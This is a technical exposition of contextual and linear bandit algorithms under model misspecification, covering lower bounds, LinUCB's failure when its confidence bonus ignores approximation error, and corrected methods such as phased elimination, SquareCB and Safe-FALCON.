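Write down a table with m rows and m columns. Row i holds the predictions of the linear function that fits when action i pays. The diagonal entries are close to 1 and the others close to 0, so the table resembles an identity matrix. Its rank is at most d, however, because each entry is an inner product of d features with d coefficients. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry makes the diagonal exactly 1 and leaves every other entry no larger than s = ε/(1 − ε). For any matrix of rank at most d, the square of the diagonal sum is at most d times the sum of all the squared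 entries, so

m² ≤ d·(m + m(m − 1)s²).

When ds² is below 1, this caps m at d(1 − s²)/(1 − ds²). With 1,000 features and ε = 0.02, at most about 1,700 actions could be the one with the payoff, even in a catalogue of a million. At ε = 0.03 the cap is about 23,000. Once ε reaches 1/(1 + √d), here about 0.031, the cap disappears, and the features may allow any action to be the one with the payoff.

This quantifies Van Roy and Dong's explanation. It also implies that when actions far outnumber features, the reward of a single hidden action can be at most about (1 + √d)ε. The Kerdock features, with d = 1024, reach that limit of 33ε.

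For larger tolerances, Noga Alon proved sharper results in 2003 about matrices close to the identity. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Chawin and Haviv, 2025) uses them to show that some incomplete tables are computationally hard to fill in. By Alon's bound, k directions with inner products of at most η need at least on the order of log k/(η²·log(1/η)) dimensions, while random vectors need 8 log k/η². Apart from constants, a proof that hides a single payoff can therefore improve the exponent in the lower bound of Lattimore and colleagues by at most a factor of log(1/η).

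### Whether random features weaken the reply

Du and colleagues argue that their hard cases are not pathological, because almost all feature maps produce one. The probability calculation above supports this, since random vectors fail with probability below 1/k². This seems to weaken Van Roy and Dong's reply, which would be less reassuring if typical features were uninformative.

But "almost all" here refers to features drawn uniformly at random, without regard to the rewards. Such features are the clearest case of uninformative ones. News sites don't choose article features this way, and the theorem implies nothing about how often features that people design, or that a neural network learns from data, are hard. The reply therefore still holds on this point.

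The square-root factor can appear even when the features are informative. Suppose we add one more feature to the Kerdock features, equal to 1 for the original 524,288 actions and 0 for a million new actions whose other features are all zero. Every original action has reward 0.5, except the hidden one, which has reward 0.5 + 33ε, and the new actions have reward 0. The added feature lets the learner discard the million new actions after a query or two, but the extra 33ε is as hard to find as before. At ε = 0.01 that is 0.33, more than a third of the best available reward. Features can therefore explain most of the differences in reward between actions and still not help the learner find the rest, which can be √d times the error that a designer measured.

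With 1,000 features, for instance, an error of 0.05 guarantees little when the best action has a reward of 1. In a later version of their paper, Du and colleagues credited both follow-up papers with showing that the lower bound depends on ε and d in the right way.

Later work has asked whether a clear winner makes the search easier. In the hidden-action problem the gap, meaning the difference in mean reward between the best action and another, is the same for every losing action. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) contains a version of the lower bound for gaps up to

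(ε/3)·√((d − 1)/(8 log k)).

On some problems in that range, the linear model gives no improvement over a bandit algorithm that ignores the features. With a million actions and 1,000 features, the range extends only to gaps of about ε. The result then adds little, because even the best linear coefficients can misrank two actions whose rewards differ by less than 2ε. With 100,000 features the limit rises to 10ε, well above 2ε, and the result becomes significant.

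*Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) studies a stricter task, in which the learner must certify which actions are close to the best. (The ε in its title is the tolerance for "close", not the approximation error.) If the learner must allow for approximation errors above a certain threshold, the lower bound on the number of samples is the same as for a learner without features. The threshold depends on the rewards and is never larger than the difference between the highest and lowest mean reward. A learner who knows that the model is wrong, but has no upper limit on the error, is effectively in the same position. It can still run least squares on an optimal design, which does not require knowing ε, and lose at most about ε√d, but it cannot tell how large that loss might be.

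## How an optimistic algorithm can lose far more

When LinUCB overrates an action, it plays that action, and the resulting rewards lower its estimate. When it underrates the best action, it plays that action and collects the data needed to correct the estimate only if the bonus is large enough. The usual bonus shrinks as data accumulate, which is safe against random noise but not against a model error that repeats with every play.

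### A confidence set around the wrong coefficients

After t rounds, the least-squares estimate differs from the best coefficients θ by

θ̂ − θ = G⁻¹ΣXₛηₛ + G⁻¹ΣXₛΔₛ − λG⁻¹θ,

where ηₛ is the noise in round s and Δₛ is the deviation at the action played. The radius β covers the first and last terms but not the middle one.

The projection bound limits the middle term to ε√t, in the same units as β. Some sequences of actions reach this limit. The radius grows only like √(d·log t), so model error can eventually push θ out of the ellipsoid. With ε = 0.01 and a radius of 9.5, this can happen after about 900,000 rounds.

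From then on, more data can make things worse. The ellipsoid keeps shrinking in the directions that the learner plays, but its centre stays away from θ. The scores are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds on the true means, so the best action can score lower than a worse one. LinUCB then plays the worse action. If the rewards from that action give information about the best one, LinUCB may still recover. Otherwise it makes the same choice in every later round.

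### A two-dimensional example

Lattimore and colleagues constructed a problem in 2019 in which this happens. It has two features and no noise, and the best coefficients are θ = (1/2, −1/2). In the first half of the n rounds, only one action is available per round, alternating between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The linear predictions for these actions are ε/2 and −ε/2. The true rewards differ from them by −ε and +ε, the model errors, so they are −ε/2 and ε/2. A learner who sees these rewards will conclude that the coefficients are (−1/2, 1/2), with both signs reversed.

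In the second half the learner can choose between (2, 1), which is worth 1/2, and (0, 0), which is worth nothing. Each small action has had n/4 plays, so with λ = 1 the matrix G is 1 + nε²/4 times the identity, and the estimate for (2, 1) is

−(nε²/8)/(1 + nε²/4).

With the paper's own numbers, this tends to −1/2 for large n, although the paper gives a limit of −1. LinUCB loses 1/2 in each of n/2 rounds, so its regret is n/4 rather than the n/2 given in the paper. The regret still grows in proportion to n.

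The action (0, 0) has an estimate and a bonus of zero, so LinUCB plays (2, 1) only if that action's score is above zero. The table shows this score at the start of the second half for ε = 0.01, using the paper's radius, β = 1 + √(2·log n + d·log(1 + n/d)).

| Rounds n | Estimate for (2, 1) | Bonus | Score | Loss per round in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | −0.481 | 3.657 | 3.177 | 0 |
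| 10⁷ | −0.498 | 1.262 | 0.764 | 0 |
| 10⁸ | −0.500 | 0.425 | −0.075 | 0.5 |
| 10⁹ | −0.500 | 0.142 | −0.358 | 0.5 |

In the shorter runs, the bonus is large enough to make LinUCB try (2, 1), and the reward of 1/2 raises its estimate towards the truth. In a run of 10⁸ rounds, LinUCB collects so much misleading data that the bonus no longer covers the error. The true coefficients are then about 71 from the centre of the confidence ellipsoid, whose radius is 9.5. The behaviour changes at about 71 million rounds.

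Once LinUCB has rejected (2, 1), it never plays it again, because playing (0, 0) adds nothing to G or to the sum of rewards, so the estimate and the bonus don't change. Over 10⁸ rounds the total loss is 25 million. If LinUCB were forced to play (2, 1) 53 times, the action's score would rise above zero, and LinUCB would then keep choosing it on its own.

A loss of 0.5 per round is 50ε, and the problem has only two features. The loss stays at 0.5 for smaller ε as long as n exceeds about 80β²/ε², so the ratio of loss to ε grows as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.001 and enough rounds, LinUCB loses 500ε per round. No function of d can therefore bound its amplification factor. The same failure can occur with one feature. If the only action in the first half has feature value ε and a true reward of −ε/2 instead of ε/2, LinUCB ends up rejecting an action with feature value 1 and reward 1/2.

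The vector (2, 1) has length √5, but the paper assumes lengths of at most 1. We can scale it down to length 1 to meet this assumption. This divides its reward and its score by √5, so LinUCB still rejects it, and the loss per round falls from 0.5 to 0.22.

The failure depends on the order in which actions appear. If (2, 1) were available from the start, its first score would be about 21, and LinUCB would play it before the small actions could skew the estimated coefficients. The example also relies on a model error that is small in absolute terms but twice as large as the linear reward it distorts. Both conditions are plausible on a news site, where new articles keep arriving and the learner scores them with coefficients fitted to old ones.

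### A bonus that includes the model error

If the learner knows ε, it can add the missing term to the bonus. Each deviation is at most ε in size, so together they shift the prediction at action a by at most

ε·Σ|aᵀG⁻¹Xₛ|,

which the learner can compute from the actions it has played. The corrected algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues plays the action that maximises

⟨a, θ̂⟩ + β·w(a) + ε·Σ|aᵀG⁻¹Xₛ|.

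With high probability, every score is now at least ⟨a, θ⟩, whatever the signs of the errors. In the example with 10⁸ rounds, the new term adds 3.0 to the score of (2, 1), raising it to 2.92. The errors had lowered the estimate by only 1, from 1/2 to −1/2, because the errors in the two coefficients partly cancel at (2, 1). The bonus has to allow for errors that add up.

The regret bound follows the usual argument for LinUCB. The linear value of the chosen action is below that of the best action by at most twice its total bonus, and moving from linear values to true means costs at most another 2ε. The regret of round t is therefore at most

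2β·w(Xₜ) + 2ε·Σ|XₜᵀG⁻¹Xₛ| + 2ε.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum over s is at most √t·w(Xₜ). Over n rounds the values of √t·w(Xₜ) add up to at most n√(2d·log(1 + n/d)), by the same calculation that bounds the average prediction error of least squares. The total regret is of order

d√n·log n + εn√(d·log n).

The loss that remains per round is of order ε√d, up to the root of a logarithm.

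The idea of enlarging the bonus came from a 2019 algorithm for linear MDPs by Jin and colleagues, which added ε√t·w(a), up to constants. The sum that Lattimore and colleagues use is never larger and can be much smaller. If the learner has played each of d coordinate directions equally often, the sum gives each of those directions a bonus of about ε, while the simpler formula gives about ε√d.

*Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Vial, Parulekar and colleagues, 2021) points out that the simpler formula can also force the learner to explore far too much. Suppose there are d actions, each with its own feature, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the learner sets the width in advance for the whole run, the extra bonus after N plays of an action is about ε√n/√N. This stays above 1, the largest possible difference in reward, until N reaches about nε². With ε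 = 0.01 and n = 10⁸, the learner has to play every action about 10,000 times, even the worst ones. The data-dependent sum avoids this problem in this example, because plays of the other actions add nothing to it and the extra bonus is at most ε.

Vial and colleagues solved the problem differently, by raising the penalty λ from 1 to 1 + nε². The extra bonus is then of order 1 from the first round. In the two-dimensional example with 10⁸ rounds, the larger penalty shrinks the misleading estimate for (2, 1) from −0.5 to −0.1. It also improves the guarantee by replacing the logarithm of n with the logarithm of 1/ε² once n exceeds 1/ε², so the bound on the loss per round stops growing with n.

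Both corrections require a value for ε. If the value is too high, the learner's guarantee gets proportionally worse, and if it is too low, the scores may again fail to be upper bounds. In 2019 Lattimore and colleagues knew of no algorithm with a comparable guarantee for changing action sets and unknown ε. Such algorithms have existed since 2021, and *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for contexts that follow a Markov chain.

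A learner can sometimes reduce the error instead of allowing for it. *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (Li and Stoltz, 2026) studies rewards that depend on a hidden state, such as whether an economy is growing or in crisis. The state changes at random and each state has its own coefficients, so a learner who ignores the state has a wrong model. Li and Stoltz's algorithm estimates the probability of each state from the observed contexts and feeds these probabilities into a staged version of LinUCB. They prove a regret bound of order n to the power 7/8, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. Regret is measured against a learner who knows how the states evolve and which coefficients belong to each, but must also infer the current state from the contexts.

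### Unavoidable loss, the failure of optimism and the price of correcting it

How much of the 25 million could a better algorithm have saved? A second problem gives the answer. Keep the same features, but let the true coefficients be (−1/2, 1/2) and the linear model exact. The small actions now pay −ε/2 and ε/2, exactly as before, but (2, 1) is worth −1/2. When the second half begins, the data are identical in the two problems, so no algorithm can tell them apart without playing (2, 1). For ε = 0.01 and n = 10⁸ the total losses are:

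| Method | (2, 1) is worth 1/2, model is wrong | (2, 1) is worth −1/2, model is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Play (2, 1) once, then the better action | 0 | 0.5 |
| LinUCB | 25,000,000 | 0 |
| LinUCB with the extra bonus | 0 | about 1,900 |

The only unavoidable loss is the 0.5 from testing (2, 1) when it turns out to be bad. The rest of the loss in the LinUCB row comes from a bonus that ignores model error. The corrected algorithm loses more than it needs to when the model is exact. It plays (2, 1) about 3,800 times before the score falls below zero, because it allows for errors that are not there. This extra loss is small compared with 25 million, but the correction is unnecessary if the model is known to be exact.

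The unavoidable loss is bigger in larger problems. With the Kerdock features, every algorithm loses 33ε per round until it finds the hidden action.

The correction can also add to the loss, by an amount that grows slowly with the problem. In the worst-case bounds, it multiplies ε√d by a constant and √(log n). With d = 100, ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, ε√d is 0.1, but the model error contributes up to 0.88 per round to the bound for the corrected algorithm. For rewards between 0 and 1, a guarantee of 0.88 is close to useless. The bound is pessimistic, however, because it assumes that the errors always work against the learner, and the corrected algorithm lost nothing in the first problem above. The correction does provide a limit on the loss that shrinks with ε, which LinUCB with its usual bonus lacks.

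### Whether optimism or the width of the bonus causes the failure

One could conclude from the example that optimism is the wrong principle for a learner with an imperfect model, because it makes a mistake permanent. LinUCB never chooses an action whose score is below the highest, however little reward a check would lose. Here, 53 checks would have prevented a loss of 25 million.

An algorithm without optimism does well on the same problem. Vial and colleagues describe a rule that first checks the uncertainty w(a) of each available action. If any uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, the rule plays the most uncertain action and adds the result to its regression data. Otherwise it plays the action with the highest estimate and leaves the result out. With a threshold of 2ε = 0.02, it ignores the data from the first half of the example, because the small actions have an uncertainty of only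 0.01. It then plays (2, 1) about 2,500 times and learns the correct value. If (2, 1) is worth −1/2, those plays lose about 1,250, less than the corrected LinUCB loses.

Standard optimistic algorithms can also be suboptimal when the linear model is exact, as Lattimore and Szepesvári showed in 2017 for linear bandits with finitely many actions. An action that cannot be the best may still be worth playing for what it reveals about the others, but these algorithms can neglect it.

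However, the scores that caused LinUCB to fail were too low to be optimistic. An optimistic score for (2, 1) must be at least 0.5, and LinUCB gave it −0.075. The corrected algorithm uses the same rule with a wider bonus and avoids the problem. Removing the bonus would make things worse, because a learner that always picks the highest estimate would reject (2, 1) in all four runs in the table.

Recent work on exactly linear rewards supports this second reading. In *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026) studied when the algorithm still works if the radius β is replaced by an arbitrary fixed number α. In one of their problems, the action set is a diamond with corners at ±(1, 0) and ±(0, 1/2), and the true coefficients are (1/4, 1). The best action, (0, 1/2), is worth 1/2. The algorithm starts with one of the longer corners, ±(1, 0), because they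 have the largest bonus, and learns that (1, 0) is worth about 1/4. The untried corner (0, 1/2) has an estimate of zero and, if α is at most 3/16, a bonus of at most 0.094. With noise of scale 1/8, at least 49% of runs never play the best action and so lose at least 1/4 in every round.

The model in this problem is perfect, yet the algorithm fails in the same way as in the example of Lattimore and colleagues. A bonus too small for the actual error is enough to cause this failure, whether the error comes from noise or from the model.

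The same paper also shows that low regret does not always require a valid confidence set. If the action set is a ball, an ellipsoid or another body whose surface is curved everywhere, regret grows only like √n, up to logarithmic factors, for every fixed positive α. On such a set the chosen action changes smoothly with the estimate, so even a small bonus shifts the choice slightly towards poorly explored directions in every round, and together these shifts provide enough exploration. On a diamond, a small bonus usually leaves the choice at the same corner, and the algorithm learns nothing new.

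The theorem does not imply that curvature also protects LinUCB from model error. It assumes a fixed action set, and its proof relies on the true coefficients staying within β of the estimate, a condition that fails under model error.

The narrow bonus seems to cause the failure, and optimism explains why it lasts. So if the learner has a reasonable upper bound on ε, it can keep LinUCB and widen the bonus. Otherwise, it needs some exploration that does not depend on the scores.

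LinUCB can also be safe without modification. Liu, Yin and Wang proved this in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) for model errors that are a small enough fraction of each action's gap, and a later version of that work, *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), reaches the same conclusion. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) proves it for rewards inside a "robust" region, even if the linear model fits them badly. Gopalan and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that LinUCB tolerates very small errors when the action set is fixed. Lattimore and colleagues note that Gopalan's condition limits the total squared error over all actions, whose square root can be as large as ε√k, or 1,000ε with a million actions.

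### What simulations have found

Experiments with LinUCB under a wrong model are less decisive than the theory. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, asked whether the algorithm's behaviour settles down, which the usual confidence intervals computed after an experiment depend on. They drew contexts independently from one fixed distribution, without the unfavourable switch halfway through the two-dimensional example. Even so, they constructed environments in which standard algorithms with a wrong model oscillate, or settle on different limits in different runs. LinUCB is among the algorithms that may fail to settle.

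They trace the instability to the coupling between exploration and the reward model, and to always choosing the action with the highest score. Near a tie, a tiny change in the estimate can switch the action, which changes the data and then the estimate again. Rules that move probability gradually from one action to another are more stable. Boltzmann sampling, which picks each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated reward, is one example when its temperature is high enough to keep the choice fairly random. This supports the view that part of the difficulty lies in how LinUCB chooses and not only in the width of its bonus. However, stability here means that the estimates converge, and an algorithm could still settle on a poor action.

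Ben Yahmed and colleagues measured how the radius affects regret when the linear model is exact. They used the unit ball in 10 dimensions, a valid radius of β = 20 and 16,300 rounds, and averaged 48 runs for each of six radii between β/256 and 2β. Regret grew like √t at every radius. It was lowest at β/4, about 40% below the regret at β, although the confidence set at β/4 missed the true coefficients in about three quarters of the rounds. At β/16 or less, the set almost always missed them.

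Practitioners who shrink the bonus to improve results on well-behaved problems like this one are therefore acting reasonably. But a smaller bonus also makes LinUCB more vulnerable to model error. In the two-dimensional example, with a quarter of the usual bonus, LinUCB would already reject (2, 1) in the run of 10⁷ rounds, while with the full bonus it still does not.

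## Bandit algorithms whose loss stays proportional to the approximation error

LinUCB achieves regret of order d√n on linear problems because it leaves most actions almost untried. Ghosh and colleagues proved in 2017 that every algorithm with regret of this order on linear problems can have regret that grows in proportion to n if the reward of a single action departs far enough from the linear formula.

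The proof starts with an algorithm whose regret over n rounds is at most d√n on every exactly linear problem. With d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, that bound is 10,000. Suppose one action has a mean reward of 0.5 and 60,000 others have a mean reward of zero, all exactly as a linear formula predicts. Each play of a zero-reward action loses 0.5, so the algorithm can make at most 20,000 such plays on average. That is a third of a play per action, so the algorithm tries at least one of them with probability 1/3 or less. If that action's mean reward is raised to 1, the algorithm's data don't change until it plays the action. With probability at least 2/3, it never does and loses at least 0.5 in every round, so its expected regret is at least n/3.

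Ghosh and colleagues need only about √n actions for this. With so few actions, the algorithm may play the changed action a few times, but they show that this reduces the probability of overlooking it by at most a constant factor. That factor can be very small, so the version with 60,000 actions matters more in practice.

The theorem rules out having both d√n regret on linear problems and regret that grows more slowly than n on all other problems. It does not rule out a loss proportional to ε, because the error in this example is large as well as the loss. One reward differs by 1 from the original linear formula.

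### Testing for linearity first

Ghosh and colleagues proposed a test of whether the rewards are close to linear. The learner picks d + 1 actions and plays each the same number of times. It fits a linear model to the first d and uses it to predict the reward of the last. If the confidence interval for this prediction overlaps the one for the last action's measured average, the learner runs LinUCB for the remaining rounds. Otherwise it discards the features and runs ordinary UCB, which keeps a separate estimate for every action.

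On linear problems, this method keeps the d√n regret rate. It also works when the errors are so widespread that almost any d + 1 actions would reveal an error of at least a fixed size. The regret is then of order √(kn) for k actions, plus a term proportional to n from the small probability that the method misclassifies the problem.

They tried the method on Yahoo's Learning to Rank data, which they grouped into 500 clusters that served as actions, each with 50 features. The linear fit had an average error of 0.15 and a maximum error of 0.67, compared with an average reward of 1.13. With 70 plays of each tested action, the test took 3,570 rounds and correctly rejected the linear model. With 10 plays each, it wrongly accepted the model, and the learner incurred LinUCB's high regret.

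The test helps little on the problem in the proof, because a learner that tests 11 of the 60,001 actions has about a 1 in 5,500 chance of testing the changed one.

A test that switches to UCB when it detects approximation error also forces a choice between trusting the features completely and ignoring them. Suppose a site has 100,000 articles, d = 25 features and an approximation error of ε = 0.01. A long enough test would detect the error and switch to UCB, which has a regret of about 0.32 per round over a million rounds, ignoring constants. An algorithm that kept the features and lost ε√d per round would lose only 0.05.

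### Phased elimination

Lattimore and colleagues obtained this kind of guarantee for a fixed set of k actions with an algorithm called phased elimination. It works in episodes:

1. Start with all the actions and a budget of m = 4d·log log d + 16 plays.
2. Compute a near-optimal design over the remaining actions and play each action in proportion to its weight, rounding up.
3. Fit least squares to the rewards from this episode only.
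4. Drop every action whose prediction is more than 2√((4d/m)·log(nk)) below the highest prediction.
5. Double m and go back to step 2.

If the remaining actions no longer span all d dimensions, the algorithm continues in the smaller space that they do span.

The learner plans each episode before seeing any of that episode's rewards. This avoids the difficulty that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had to solve for LinUCB, where each choice depends on earlier rewards. Textbook confidence intervals apply to each action separately, and making them hold for all k actions and n rounds adds only a factor of log(nk). The design also keeps the uncertainty low at every remaining action, so the learner does not need an exploration bonus.

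Random noise shifts a prediction by at most √((4d/m)·log(nk)) with high probability, and the model error shifts it by at most 2ε√d. After an episode of m plays, the surviving actions are therefore within about √(d·log(nk)/m) + ε√d of the best one that was available, ignoring constants. The next episode has 2m plays, so its regret from noise is about √(dm·log(nk)). These amounts grow geometrically and the last one dominates the sum. If the rewards of any two actions differ by at most 1, the total regret is at most a constant times

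√(dn·log(nk)) + εn√d·log n.

The computation is modest. Finding the designs takes on the order of kd²·log log d·log n operations over the whole run, and updating the least-squares matrices takes about nd².

### Why not knowing ε costs a logarithm

The threshold in step 4 allows for noise but not for model error. Model error can therefore lower the estimate of the best action and raise that of a slightly worse one, causing the algorithm to drop the best action. Some action within 2ε(1 + 2√d) of it always survives, but the algorithm can drop the best remaining action in the next episode for the same reason. After ℓ episodes, the best surviving action can be up to 2εℓ(1 + 2√d) worse than the original best action, and a run of n rounds has about log n episodes.

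If the learner knows ε, it can widen the threshold by 4ε√d. The best action then survives every episode with high probability, and the factor log n disappears from the second term.

At realistic problem sizes, the logarithm can make the guarantee useless. With d = 25, ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, the algorithm has 13 episodes. Each can lower the best surviving reward by 0.22, so after five episodes the total drop can exceed the whole range of rewards.

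But the algorithm is unlikely to drop the best action in an early episode. With k = 1,000, the threshold is 7.9 in the first episode and stays above 1 for the first six, which last about 9,000 rounds, so the algorithm will rarely drop any action. The best action can fall below the threshold in an early episode only if the noise is close to its extreme value.

Doubling the width of the threshold rules this out, and the same inequalities show that the algorithm does not eliminate the best action in any episode shorter than about 170,000 plays. Only the twelfth and thirteenth episodes are longer. The log n in the bound therefore overstates the loss that the version with the wider threshold would suffer, even if ε is unknown.

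### When the model error overtakes the noise

How long does it take for the model error to matter? Keep d = 25, k = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, and ignore the constants and the last logarithm. The two terms of the bound are equal when

√(dn·log(nk)) = εn√d, or n = log(nk)/ε².

The two terms become equal after about 190,000 rounds, when each is about 9,500, or 0.05 per round. The noise term is four times the model error term in a run of 10,000 rounds, and less than a sixth of it in a run of ten million. Both terms contain √d, so adding features changes the crossover only if it changes ε. Halving ε makes the crossover come roughly four times later.

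This figure depends heavily on which logarithms and constants are dropped. If the last logarithm is kept, the second term overtakes the first after about 2,400 rounds. With the constants from the proof, the noise and model error in a single episode do not become equal until the episode has more than 800,000 plays. The calculation is a guide to the order of magnitude and is too rough for setting a stopping time.

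An algorithm that ignores the features eventually does better, here after about 400,000 rounds. A larger catalogue postpones this point in proportion to k.

### SquareCB: exploring according to predicted rewards

Phased elimination requires the same actions to stay available throughout an episode. LinUCB with the corrected bonus allows the actions to change, but the learner must know ε.

Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, replaced the confidence set with randomisation. Their algorithm, SquareCB, uses any method that predicts rewards online and has a small total squared error compared with the best function in a given class. In each round it gets a predicted reward for each of the K available actions. It plays an action whose prediction is g below the highest with probability

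1/(K + γg),

and gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest prediction. The parameter γ controls how much the algorithm exploits its predictions. With γ = 100 and predictions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the three probabilities are about 90%, 8% and 2%.

Foster and Rakhlin proved that, whatever the true rewards are, the expected loss in a round is at most

2K/γ + (γ/4) × (expected squared prediction error of the action played).

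The first term is the cost of exploring, and the second is the cost of trusting the predictions too much. If the squared error cannot fall below about ε², the best choice of γ is of order √K/ε, and the sum is then of order ε√K. The full bound for linear models is of order

√(dKn·log(n/d)) + εn√K.

The factor depends on the number of actions because the proof uses only how well the method predicts, and no other property of the function class. Low prediction error at the actions the learner plays implies little about the others, so the learner has to keep trying all of them. For linear models, the K in the first term is a disadvantage, since other algorithms depend on K only through a logarithm. In the second term, √K is smaller than √d when there are fewer actions than features. With 10 articles per page view and 100 features, this term adds a loss of about 3.2ε per round instead of 10ε.

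SquareCB never rejects an action permanently. In the two-dimensional example above, LinUCB lost 25 million over 10⁸ rounds by not playing (2, 1). With ε = 0.01, Foster and Rakhlin's setting makes γ about 200. If SquareCB uses the same least-squares predictions as LinUCB, it predicts −0.5 for (2, 1) when the second half begins and plays it about once in 102 rounds. After about 500 plays, or 20,000 rounds, the prediction turns positive and (2, 1) becomes the preferred action.

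SquareCB then keeps playing the worse action once in 102 rounds, so its total loss is about 255,000, which is 1% of LinUCB's. If (2, 1) were really worth −0.5, SquareCB would still lose about 245,000, while the corrected LinUCB would lose about 1,900. SquareCB loses about 0.005 per round here, half of ε, because it never stops exploring.

The method still needs ε to set γ, where ε is, as before, the maximum approximation error over all contexts and actions. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the contexts in response to the learner's past actions.

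### Running many copies with different guesses

The learner cannot simply estimate ε and plug it in, because ε depends on the rewards of actions the learner has hardly tried. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) solved the problem that Lattimore and colleagues had left open. It first replaced K with d, then removed the need to know ε.

For the first step, they changed SquareCB's probabilities to maximise the average predicted reward plus 1/γ times the logarithm of a determinant, which measures how widely the chosen features spread. If all predictions are equal, only the determinant matters and the rule amounts to an optimal design. As γ grows, the rule moves probability towards actions with high predictions. The loss from exploring falls from order K/γ to d/γ, and balancing the terms as before gives a loss of order ε√d per round.

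The second step is to run about log n copies of the algorithm, each tuned to a different guess for ε. The guesses are e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on. A run of a million rounds needs 13 copies, with guesses from 0.37 down to about 0.000002. If the true ε is 0.01, the fifth copy, with a guess of 0.0067, is close enough. If a copy's guess is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, its model-error term is about five times as large as with a correct guess. A master bandit algorithm treats the copies as actions and picks one to follow in each round.

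A copy learns only in rounds when the master follows it. If the master follows the right copy in one round out of 100, that copy has a hundredth of the data, and the learning part of its regret bound grows by a factor of 10. The right copy may therefore look bad because the master has rarely followed it. Foster and colleagues use a master whose own regret bound contains a negative term that grows at the same rate and cancels this increase.

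The learner must set the size of the master's negative term in advance. The right size usually depends on the best copy's regret, which the learner does not yet know. Here, rarely choosing the best copy inflates only the learning part of the bound and not the part with ε, so the learner can set the master's parameters without knowing ε.

The result for linear contextual bandits is a regret of order

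d√n·log n + εn√d.

The second term has no logarithm, so an algorithm can avoid the extra log n of phased elimination without knowing ε. With d = 25 and ε = 0.01, however, this model-error term exceeds the first term, which comes from learning, only after about 83 million rounds, ignoring constants. The guarantee is for average regret and assumes that the learner's choices do not affect the contexts.

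The ε in this bound is the root mean square, over rounds, of the largest error among the actions available in each round. It can be much smaller than the maximum error used so far. If the linear model is exact in 99% of rounds and off by 0.1 in the rest, the maximum is 0.1 but this ε is 0.01. If one badly fitted article is available in every round, though, ε is at least that article's root mean square error.

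Foster and colleagues also replaced √d with the square root of the average dimension that the available actions span. Ten articles span at most nine dimensions around their average, so the factor is at most 3 even with 100 features. The learner doesn't have to choose between the √K and √d bounds in advance, although the loss from learning may still depend on d.

### Reverting when rewards fall

Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, avoided running many copies by monitoring the rewards. They started from the algorithm FALCON+, which explores much as SquareCB does but refits its model only at the end of each epoch, and each epoch is twice as long as the one before.

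A simple example with two actions and a context x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 illustrates the danger. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always gives 0.5. In 50 simulations with a linear model, FALCON+'s average regret fell at first and then rose, and individual runs swung between very good and very bad epochs.

If the data on action 1 cover all values of x, the best-fitting line is 1.5x − 0.25, which crosses 0.5 at x = 0.5. The resulting policy is perfect, although the line is off by 0.5 near the jump. But a learner that follows this policy plays action 1 almost only when x is above 0.5, where its reward is always 1. The next fit is close to a flat line at 1, so the learner plays action 1 for every x and loses 0.25 per round on average. Those mistakes supply the missing data for x below 0.5, so the following fit is good again and the cycle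 repeats.

Their algorithm, Safe-FALCON, continually tests for a drop in cumulative reward that would not occur if the model were correct. When it finds one, it returns to an earlier policy that was performing well and never resumes the normal schedule. The learner does not need to know ε because it detects lost reward rather than model error. Until the exploration rate falls to about ε, regret per round decreases as it would with a correct model. It is then of order ε√K, and the test prevents it from staying much higher afterward.

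The total overhead is of order εn√K, where ε is an average in a stronger sense than before. It is the root mean square error of the best fit over random contexts and the actions a policy plays, for the worst policy that chooses actions from the model's predictions. In the example this is about 0.25, compared with a maximum error of 0.5. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.35 per round, which is worse than the 0.25 that a learner loses by always playing the same action. The guarantee therefore does not help in the example that motivated it, although it would with smaller errors.

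The method is more practical than running copies because it needs only an ordinary regression routine, and it saves a factor of √(log n) in the first term. But it requires the contexts to come from a fixed distribution, while the copies approach allows any sequence of contexts fixed in advance. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound of order ε√K per round for algorithms that learn only through regression. They describe an earlier algorithm by Neu and Olkhovskaya (2020) that has an overhead of εn√d without knowing ε, but requires the learner to know the exact covariance of the contexts.

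Another way to avoid ε is to measure regret against the best policy in a given set instead of the best possible action, as older algorithms based on classification do. In the example with the jump, the policy "play action 1 when x is above 0.5" comes from a linear model, so such an algorithm would compete with the true optimum even though the maximum error is 0.5. Foster and Rakhlin point out that these algorithms must solve classification problems that are computationally intractable even for simple sets of policies, so implementations rely on heuristics.

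### Random contexts and adversarial rewards

Algorithms that tolerate model error are also useful when the linear model is exact. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) reduces a contextual bandit with randomly drawn action sets to an ordinary linear bandit. Each coefficient vector θ defines a policy that always plays the available action with the highest predicted reward under θ. The policy's average reward is linear in the average feature vector of the actions it plays, so choosing a policy is like choosing a fixed action with that feature vector.

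The learner doesn't know the distribution of the action sets, so it estimates these average vectors from the sets it has seen. The estimation error turns the exact linear bandit into a misspecified one, with an unknown ε that shrinks from one epoch to the next. If ε is about √(d/t) after t rounds, as is typical when estimating averages for all θ at once, a regret of εt√d is only d√t, which is no more than the usual regret from learning. The reduction therefore needs an algorithm that tolerates model error. The 2026 result for contexts that follow a Markov chain, mentioned in the last section, gives a similar guarantee when successive contexts depend on each other.

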